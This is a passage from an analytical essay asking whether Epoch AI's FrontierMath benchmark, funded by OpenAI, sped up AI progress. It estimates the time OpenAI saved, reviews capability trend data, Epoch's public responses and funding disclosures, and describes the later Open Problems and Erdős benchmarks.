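These figures are rough, and Epoch has not published the real price. Mathematicians might also have charged OpenAI more than they charged a non-profit, or refused to work for it. But even at $5,000 per problem, with the other assumptions in the "High" column unchanged, the total would be about $3 million. Another commenter guessed that OpenAI had spent around $400,000 just to run o3 on the ARC-AGI puzzles.

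Money would not have stopped OpenAI from replacing FrontierMath, so any lasting benefit has to come from the time that Epoch saved it.

### How much time could OpenAI have saved?

Suppose that without FrontierMath, OpenAI would have obtained an equally good test D months later. Suppose also that until then, its progress in mathematics would have been slower by a fraction s. At the end of the D months, OpenAI would be behind by

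time lost = s × D.

After that, it would have the same tools as in the real world and progress at the same speed, so the gap would stop growing. For example, if OpenAI had waited six months for a test and worked 20% more slowly in the meantime, it would have lost 1.2 months.

The history of FrontierMath gives an idea of D. *All of meemi's Comments + Replies* dates the start of the work to around September 2024. Epoch had 180 problems by late November and 300 by the end of February, so the full set took about six months. If OpenAI had started its own benchmark in December 2024, when it said at the o3 launch that existing tests were nearly saturated, it could have finished around June 2025, a little over six months after it received the set it used for o3.

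OpenAI might have built a similar benchmark faster on its own, because a rich company can hire more people. In Epoch AI's 2026 podcast *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, Greg Burnham says of a later FrontierMath benchmark that many mathematicians can write problems at the same time, though speeding up the reviewing takes longer. OpenAI might also have been slower, since Epoch was the one looking for a funder and OpenAI may not have thought of the project itself. Google had its own tests in time for the July 2025 olympiad, eight months after FrontierMath came out, though olympiad problems are easier to write than research-level ones.

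The value of s is mostly a guess. The table shows how the result depends on it.

| Slowdown without the test | Replacement after 3 months | After 6 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 days | 9 days | 18 days |
| 20% | 18 days | 5 weeks | 10 weeks |
| 100% | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |

The bottom row is the most that the benchmark could have saved under these assumptions. It requires that OpenAI would have made no progress in mathematics without FrontierMath, which is not credible because Google and Anthropic improved their models without the secret problems and OpenAI had other tests.

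A comparison with Google suggests that s was small. By late 2025, OpenAI had held FrontierMath problems for a year, yet GPT-5.2 scored only about two points higher than Google's Gemini 3 Pro on Tiers 1–3. The companies may have differed in ability for other reasons, and Google had its own private tests. But without Epoch, OpenAI would probably have built private tests too, so Google is a reasonable guide to what OpenAI would have done.

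The time saved could be close to zero for several reasons:

- OpenAI may already have had a comparable set of problems, so that D was zero.
- Older and easier tests may have been good enough for choosing between experiments, so that s was zero.
- Something else, such as the supply of computer chips, may have determined when OpenAI could train its next large model. Finding a better method three weeks earlier would then not have brought the model forward.

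The effect could also be larger than the calculation suggests. Tier 4 gave OpenAI a second set of problems, with its own delay and benefit. Models that are better at mathematics may help researchers build the next ones, so a small lead could grow. The formula also leaves out any effect on rivals who wanted to beat OpenAI's score.

People also disagreed about how much a few weeks would matter. One participant in the LessWrong exchange accepted that FrontierMath might speed up AI somewhat, but thought the benefit of informing the world was probably greater. This person cared less about when very powerful AI arrives than about how suddenly it improves after that, and saw no clear way for the benchmark to affect how sudden the improvement is. Someone replied that suddenness does matter more, but that the information was still probably not worth the lost time.

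### Did progress speed up after November 2024?

If FrontierMath had a large effect, mathematics scores should have started rising faster after its release on November 8, 2024. They did rise faster around then, but so did scores in other fields, and the speedup seems to have begun before the release.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) combines several mathematics benchmarks, including FrontierMath, into one index. Epoch fitted eight kinds of curve to the data and checked which best predicted later results. Across this index and two others, two straight lines described the data best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast.

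The first reasoning models, OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, came out on September 12, 2024, eight weeks before FrontierMath. Too few important models were released in that time for any statistical method to reliably separate the effects of the two events. Reasoning models are a much better explanation, because they could solve problems that earlier models could not, whereas a test can only help people decide what to build. Burnham recalls in Epoch AI's podcast that some supposedly hard mathematics benchmarks were completely saturated as soon as o1 appeared. OpenAI must have developed o1 before it had many, if any, FrontierMath problems.

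Even the arrival of reasoning models combines several causes. Epoch AI notes that within a few months, developers also began to use more computation for each answer and more reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct results during training.

On other measures, the speed-up appears to have started even earlier. Epoch AI found that progress on its general index, which combines benchmarks from many fields, became 90% faster in April 2024. It also cites a 40% speed-up in October 2024 in results from METR, a non-profit that measures the length of tasks, mostly in software, that AI systems can complete. Both dates are estimates, but they fall before FrontierMath's release.

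There was also no obvious second speed-up after OpenAI received the problems. According to Epoch AI, the best score on the general index has risen in a straight line since September 2024, by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. In the year after OpenAI released the full o1 in December 2024, the best score rose about 12 points, from 142.7 to 155.1. A small boost to mathematics alone would barely show in a general index, so this evidence rules out only a large effect.

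A better test would compare mathematics with a field that had no FrontierMath. Software is a natural choice because computers can check both code and numerical answers, and developers worked hard on both. Progress on METR's measure also sped up, so software didn't need an equivalent of FrontierMath to improve faster. But these results don't show whether mathematics sped up more than software. Epoch AI scaled its mathematics index to give Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150, the same as on the general index, so the two indexes show equal progress between June 2024 and August 2025 by design.

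Progress on one measure, WeirdML, stayed steady instead of speeding up. WeirdML gives models five attempts to write working code without outside tools. Epoch suggests that developers had not focused their reinforcement learning on tasks like these, though there was only about a year of data from before reasoning models. This fits one part of the critics' argument, that AI improves fastest where developers direct their effort. It doesn't show that FrontierMath led them to focus on mathematics, because mathematics and programming were already well suited to this kind of training.

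The Chinese company DeepSeek developed its reasoning model R1 without access to the secret FrontierMath problems, so the model shows how much the training method could do by itself. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) attributes the model's gains on science and mathematics questions to large-scale reinforcement learning. R1, released on January 20, 2025, scored 139.7 on Epoch AI's general index, while DeepSeek's previous model, released less than a month earlier, scored 133.1. At 14 points a year, that difference equals almost six months of progress.

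## How did Epoch AI answer the charge of acceleration?

Epoch AI has said little about whether FrontierMath helped developers build stronger AI sooner. When critics raised this in January 2025, Epoch's reply was mostly about secrecy. In June 2025 it accepted that its projects may advance AI, but took no position on whether that would be bad. Individual employees said more, speaking for themselves. Epoch has since become more open about its funding from companies and has offered all developers equal terms on its newer benchmarks. These changes address the complaints about secrecy and unfairness much better than the concern about speeding up AI development.

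### Before FrontierMath came out

In October 2024, a month before the release of FrontierMath, Daniel Filan interviewed Jaime Sevilla, Epoch's co-founder and director, on the AI risk podcast AXRP (*37 - Jaime Sevilla on Forecasting AI*). Filan asked whether Epoch's research would help people build AI, and whether listeners should worry about that. He was asking about Epoch's research in general, much of which tracked the computing power and methods behind AI models.

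Sevilla said Epoch's work would speed up AI development to some extent, because understanding AI better helps people build better AI. But he thought companies already knew much of what Epoch published, so its work was probably not critical to them, while everyone else would be better informed and better prepared. He found this trade-off hard to judge and said he was "very confused" about how fast AI should go. Some days he thought society would benefit from more time, and other days he thought it should accept the risk and go faster, perhaps because more capable AI could help make AI safe.

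Filan then questioned the idea that companies already knew what Epoch knew. Research suggests that people who focus on forecasting can do about as well as intelligence analysts with access to secrets, so Epoch might understand AI trends better than the companies. Sevilla partly agreed, saying that Epoch looked at the field as a whole while companies looked at the details. This weakened his defense, because the more Epoch knows that companies don't, the more its publications can help them.

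Sevilla's best example of the benefits of Epoch's work was regulation. A US executive order had placed extra requirements on AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and he suspected that officials had used Epoch's data to set the threshold just above what any model had reached.

His argument works less well for FrontierMath. OpenAI paid for the benchmark, so it presumably expected to get something it didn't already have. Officials can also write a limit on computing power into a rule, but it is much less clear what they should do when a model's mathematics score rises from 2% to 25%.

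### The replies of January 2025

Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, replied on LessWrong to the complaint about OpenAI's role, mostly to apologize for the secrecy. He came closest to addressing acceleration when he wrote that FrontierMath was "conceived and presented as an evaluation tool" from the start, and that OpenAI had agreed not to train on it.

That did not answer the critics, who thought the benchmark would speed up research because developers would test their models on it often, not because they would train on it. One commenter asked Epoch to state in writing whether OpenAI had also agreed not to use the test to improve its training process, and if so, why OpenAI had needed the data. Besiroglu does not seem to have replied.

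Another commenter warned that an even harder set of problems could speed up OpenAI further, and urged Epoch not to share it with the company. Epoch later gave OpenAI more than half of the secret Tier 4 problems.

In its formal clarification the same month, Epoch AI did not discuss acceleration. It described its mission as helping the AI community and the public understand and measure what AI can do. It also wrote that working with industry sponsors makes a benchmark "more impactful for the AI field". Epoch AI gave this as a reason to accept company money, but the critics feared that kind of impact.

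Sevilla was more direct on his own account. In a January post on X, he called slowing down AI development a mistake.

### Three employees leave to automate work

In April 2025, Besiroglu and two colleagues, Matthew Barnett and Ege Erdil, left Epoch to found Mechanize. The company builds simulated workplaces, tests and training data for AI systems, and aims to enable "the full automation of the economy" as soon as possible.

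Mechanize planned to supply both training environments and evaluations, and the same simulated workplace can serve as either. In such a simulation, an AI system might have to complete a long task with the software an office worker would use, and a grader then scores the result. The developer can train the system by rewarding high scores, or test it by only recording the score.

Critics connected this to FrontierMath because Besiroglu's defense in January had relied on the difference between a test and a tool for building AI, and three months later he was starting a company whose products could be either. He had also been associate director since Epoch's founding, so critics could not dismiss him as a junior employee with unusual views. One LessWrong commenter argued that Epoch should not have taken on harmful projects, such as its work on computer-use tests, or let Besiroglu lead them.

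Others were concerned about trust and money. Epoch had raised donations from people worried about AI risk, some of whom felt they had helped train the founders of a company that would increase that risk. People might also share less with forecasters who could later use the information to build AI. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, wondered whether Mechanize would have to pay Epoch to use its benchmarks. Epoch's X account reposted Mechanize's announcement and wished the founders luck, which one critic read as quiet approval.

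Defenders of the founders replied that the founders had not betrayed anyone, because they had argued in public for years that the benefits of automation were enormous and the usual case for AI risk was weak. An Epoch employee wrote that hiring only people who shared the safety community's views would create "an intellectual bubble", and that the community should not rely on forecasts from its own advocates alone. Another commenter compared the founders to people who had left OpenAI over safety concerns, arguing that a rule against using what you learned at a job in ways your former colleagues dislike would silence those people too.

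The departures are some evidence about Besiroglu's motives, and contributors who had thought they were helping to build a warning system had reason to feel misled. But the departures don't show whether FrontierMath sped up AI, because that depends on what OpenAI did with the problems. Mechanize also could not simply take the benchmark, because OpenAI owns the problems in Tiers 1–3.

### Sevilla's own views

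During the argument over Mechanize, Sevilla set out his beliefs in a series of posts on X. He expected AI to automate nearly all of society's work by about 2045. He worried that AI would concentrate power or gradually take control away from people, but he was not very worried about a violent AI takeover. He gave a 15% chance that AI would be bad for humans overall, and wrote that "on net I support faster development of AI, so we can benefit earlier".

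His reason was partly personal. He wrote that getting an AI-driven economic boom in 10 years rather than 20 could make a big difference to some of his older relatives. He would refuse to wait 100 years even if the delay cut the risk from 15% to 1%, because nearly everyone he knew would be dead by then. He would seriously consider waiting that long if it cut the risk a hundredfold, to 0.15%. He added that he did not think the world faced such a choice, and that it should not be up to him alone.

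Someone who agrees with Sevilla can accept that FrontierMath sped up AI and still think it was right to build it. But this does not answer the objection of contributors who disagree with him and would not have written problems if they had known the work was for OpenAI.

Sevilla also stressed that his views were not those of Epoch or its staff, who held a range of opinions. He said he had co-founded Epoch to gather evidence about AI and its risks, and had grown more skeptical of the risks as he learned more. He pointed out that *AI 2027* and *Situational Awareness*, two widely read forecasts of very rapid AI progress, rely heavily on Epoch's work even though he disagrees with both.

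His beliefs are also a poor guide to why Epoch built FrontierMath. One of his defenders on LessWrong wrote that he had not been very involved in the project. The defender thought Epoch's public information about AI generally reduced risk, but was much less sure that FrontierMath did.

### Epoch's official position

Epoch AI gave its clearest answer as an organization in *What is Epoch?* (June 5, 2025), signed by its director, Sevilla. He wrote that many of Epoch's projects "may help advance the state of the art" in AI, and gave the mathematics benchmark it had made with OpenAI as his first example. He said that advancing AI was not the goal. Epoch's staff disagreed about whether faster progress would benefit society, and the organization itself was "decidedly neutral". It would keep taking on projects that sped AI up or slowed it down, as long as their main purpose was to improve public understanding.

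The critics objected to the effects of Epoch's work, but this rule covers only its purpose. Suppose Epoch could have either given OpenAI the FrontierMath solutions or withheld them from all developers. If it ran the same tests and published the same scores, the public would learn as much either way. Both options would satisfy Epoch's rule, so the rule gives Epoch no reason to choose the second, even though only the second would satisfy most of the critics on LessWrong.

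The practical obstacle to a benchmark without OpenAI's access was money, since another sponsor might not have paid for it. Epoch could have argued that the alternative to giving OpenAI access was having no benchmark. It has not made that argument in detail, nor has it estimated how much time OpenAI gained or said how much would be too much.

Sevilla also listed the questions Epoch asks before accepting a partner. They cover what Epoch will learn about AI and from the partner, whether the partner makes important decisions, whether Epoch can publish the work, and whether the price is fair. None concerns how much the work might help the partner build stronger AI.

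He wrote that Epoch's bet on FrontierMath had "paid off" because the benchmark had become a popular measure of AI capabilities. Its popularity shows that people wanted the information, but he gave no example of a decision it had improved.

An outside donor made a fuller case for Epoch's work in *Investigating and informing the public about the trajectory of AI*, a page on the funding site Manifund. The donor worried that Epoch's publications could persuade more people to join a race to build AI, and could pressure companies by showing them that they were behind. But the donor argued that many people already believed that AI was important, and that Epoch's work added less for the leading AI companies because they were already better informed than most. Good data might also calm a race by showing the leader that it was ahead. The donor drew a comparison with the Cold War "missile gap", when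 Americans wrongly believed they had fallen behind the Soviet Union.

This argument is reasonable for charts and reports that everyone can read, but weaker for FrontierMath, because OpenAI also received something nobody else did. The donor was not confident in the conclusion either, and gave only a token amount.

### The 2026 podcast

In a 2026 episode of their podcast, Epoch AI's researchers discussed whether benchmarks were still worth building. The host suggested that some AI safety researchers might doubt it, because a benchmark like FrontierMath could now cost millions of dollars and last only a year or two.

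Tom Adamczewski, who builds benchmarks at Epoch, replied that the value of measuring AI rises with the cost, because knowing what systems can and can't do matters more when they are powerful. He asked listeners to imagine having no useful benchmarks. Greg Burnham, who leads the benchmarking team, suggested comparing the cost with AI companies' revenue. He thought a benchmark would be useful even if models had saturated it by its release, because it would replace a vague impression of progress with a number.

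They weighed the money and time required. Neither mentioned that a good benchmark might speed up AI, and the host did not ask, even though AI safety researchers had been making that complaint since January 2025.

Burnham touched on the charge indirectly when he said that AI companies were surely "not hanging off every word of benchmarks made by little shops like us", since they had well-funded tests of their own. If so, Epoch's benchmarks can't have made much difference by 2026. But he was guessing from outside the companies, and this may not have been true in late 2024, when OpenAI was paying Epoch for such a test.

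His other remark, about a benchmark of chess puzzles, suggests the opposite. He said it was best to keep such a test fairly secret and out of the spotlight so that developers would not focus on it, as they had on ARC-AGI. He worried that the scores would then stop reflecting general ability. If a prominent test can draw developers' effort, FrontierMath may have done so too, since it was far more prominent than a set of chess puzzles.

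### What Epoch changed

In January 2025, a LessWrong commenter had asked Epoch to make three public commitments. The table compares them with what Epoch did.

| Request | What Epoch did |
|---|---|
| Reveal all funding from companies | Promised in June 2025 to tell every contributor and to name the funders of each new benchmark |
| Give no company access to the benchmarks | Declined, but promised to treat companies equally, either by publishing a benchmark or by offering any company access for a fee |
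| Sign no secrecy agreements about funding or access | Made no such general promise |

Epoch also promised to keep ownership of future benchmarks. Sevilla acknowledged that OpenAI's exclusive access had "diminished confidence" in its models' FrontierMath scores.

Epoch's answer did not reassure everyone. After the dispute, Sevilla wrote on Manifund that Epoch would continue to work with OpenAI and other developers on benchmarks. Meeri, a Manifund user, complained that Epoch's fundraising page on the site did not mention industry funding. The page attributed roughly 75% of Epoch's income to the foundation Open Philanthropy, and the rest to other donors and "service agreements with collaborators". Meeri also doubted that larger donations would make Epoch less dependent on companies.

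Epoch later became mostly better at disclosing its funding. It opened *Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities* by saying that xAI had commissioned and paid for the work and that Epoch had kept full editorial control. On the page for its Open Problems benchmark, it named the funder in the first line.

Epoch AI was less clear about FrontierMath Erdős. In the announcement, it named no funder and did not say who had paid for the more than $220,000 of computing it used to test an unreleased OpenAI model. Epoch may have paid from its general budget and had no sponsor to name, but after the trouble over FrontierMath, it would have been sensible to say so.

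### Open Problems

FrontierMath: Open Problems is a set of problems that mathematicians have seriously tried and failed to solve. Epoch released a pilot version with 14 problems in January 2026 and the full benchmark in July. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organization, supported the pilot with a grant. As promised, Epoch alone owns the benchmark.

The problems are public but unsolved, so Epoch has no stored answers to compare with a model's. It chose problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check, and had the mathematicians who proposed them write a checking program, or verifier, for each.

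One of the pilot problems is about coloring networks. A red or blue line joins each pair of points in a set of 4n − 2. No red line may belong to n − 1 or more red triangles, and no blue line may belong to n or more blue ones. For n = 25, there are 98 points and 4,753 lines, so the number of possible colorings has more than 1,400 digits and no computer could try them all. But a program can check a single coloring in fewer than half a million steps by looking at the other 96 points for each line.

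Another problem is to find a polynomial of degree 23 whose Galois group is M₂₃. A polynomial's Galois group consists of the rearrangements of its roots that preserve every algebraic relation among them. Mathematicians believe that a polynomial with the group M₂₃ exists, but no known method can find one. Wrong candidates are easy to reject. For example, if a candidate splits into factors of degrees 22 and 1 modulo a suitable prime, its group must contain a rearrangement that moves 22 roots in a single cycle, and M₂₃ contains none.

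Some problems ask for a method that works for every whole number, which a program can't fully test. For these, the model submits an algorithm, and the verifier runs it on large numbers for which nobody has an answer. Success is strong evidence of a general solution but not a proof. Epoch AI also warned that a verifier might accept something less interesting than its author intended, and that a company might succeed by using a month of supercomputer time to run a search.

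In the first trials, GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think could generally solve easier versions of the problems that already had known solutions, but they showed little promise on the actual problems. Sometimes they recognized a problem as unsolved and gave up. Failure doesn't always reflect badly on a model, because some problems may be impossible to solve. In *About FrontierMath*, Epoch AI estimated that between 10% and 40% of them have no solution that its verifiers could accept.

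Any company can buy access to the verifiers on the same terms, but by July 2026 only OpenAI had done so. It was once again the only developer that could check its answers with Epoch's programs. This probably gave it a smaller advantage than before, because the problems are public and a rival could write its own checks for the simpler ones.

### FrontierMath Erdős

Erdős is the most open of the three benchmarks. The problems, code and checking method are public, and developers can use them without Epoch's permission. Nobody knew the answers beforehand, but Lean can check any proof or disproof a model writes.

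In the official run, each model had one attempt per problem and up to 72 hours, and only GPT-6 Astra solved any. Epoch then gave Astra more attempts with larger budgets, which raised its total from two problems to five:

| Problem number | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
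| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Every success on the three additional problems cost more than $300, so the official budget would have ended those attempts before they succeeded. More money did not help on the other 63 problems, where Astra failed in all 172 attempts.

The Lean requirement also makes the test harder than ordinary mathematics. When an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture in May 2026, its written proof took 18 pages, but a later Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because Lean's library lacked a deep result that the proof relied on. A model might therefore find a correct argument but run out of money before it could write it in Lean.

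### Do unsolved problems lessen the worry?

Unsolved problems are much worse than FrontierMath Tiers 1–4 for choosing between experimental models. Four of the five models scored zero on Erdős, so a developer would learn nothing by comparing any two of those four, and each full run costs about $20,000. Open Problems doesn't produce a percentage score, and Epoch removes each problem once somebody solves it. These limits remove most of the benefit that the LessWrong critics thought OpenAI would get from frequent testing, at least until models can solve many more of the problems.

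Developers could also use the verifiers in training by rewarding a model whenever a verifier accepts its answer. But there are few problems, and a model that almost never solves them would get almost no rewards to learn from. Developers can get far more practice material by writing easier problems for Lean to check.

Unsolved problems, however, are more attractive goals than a test, because solving one gives a company a new theorem to announce rather than one more point for a secret problem. Epoch wrote in its pilot announcement that it hoped to see "strong attempts" at the problems. It was also building a scaffold to let models work on them for longer, and later said it planned to share useful code. Epoch wants to know what models can do with the best available methods, but methods that get more out of a model also help anyone who wants a stronger system.

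Epoch added more to developers' incentives with Open Problems than with its benchmark of 68 Erdős problems. Companies were already working on Erdős problems, and Bloom had been listing them on a public website since 2023. Google's Formal Conjectures project had already translated 50 of the 68 into Lean, and the organization that develops Lean had built the proof checker. Epoch contributed Bloom's selection, the other 18 translations and a standard way of running the test. For Open Problems, mathematicians had to write a new verifier for each problem.

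Equal access makes the competition fairer but probably doesn't slow it. If Google and Anthropic bought the verifiers too, OpenAI would lose an advantage, and two more companies would have a tool for improving their models. That should please critics who objected to OpenAI's privileges, but it would add to the concerns of those who wanted no developer to have the tool.

The terms of the verifiers' sale meet one of the critics' concerns. OpenAI could test unfinished models on FrontierMath in secret, but a company that buys access to the Open Problems verifiers must tell Epoch and the mathematician who contributed the problem whenever a verifier accepts a solution. The company does not have to report failures, so Epoch might not learn how many attempts a success took. Epoch could still learn that an unreleased model had solved a problem no human had, the kind of early warning some contributors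 had hoped FrontierMath would provide.
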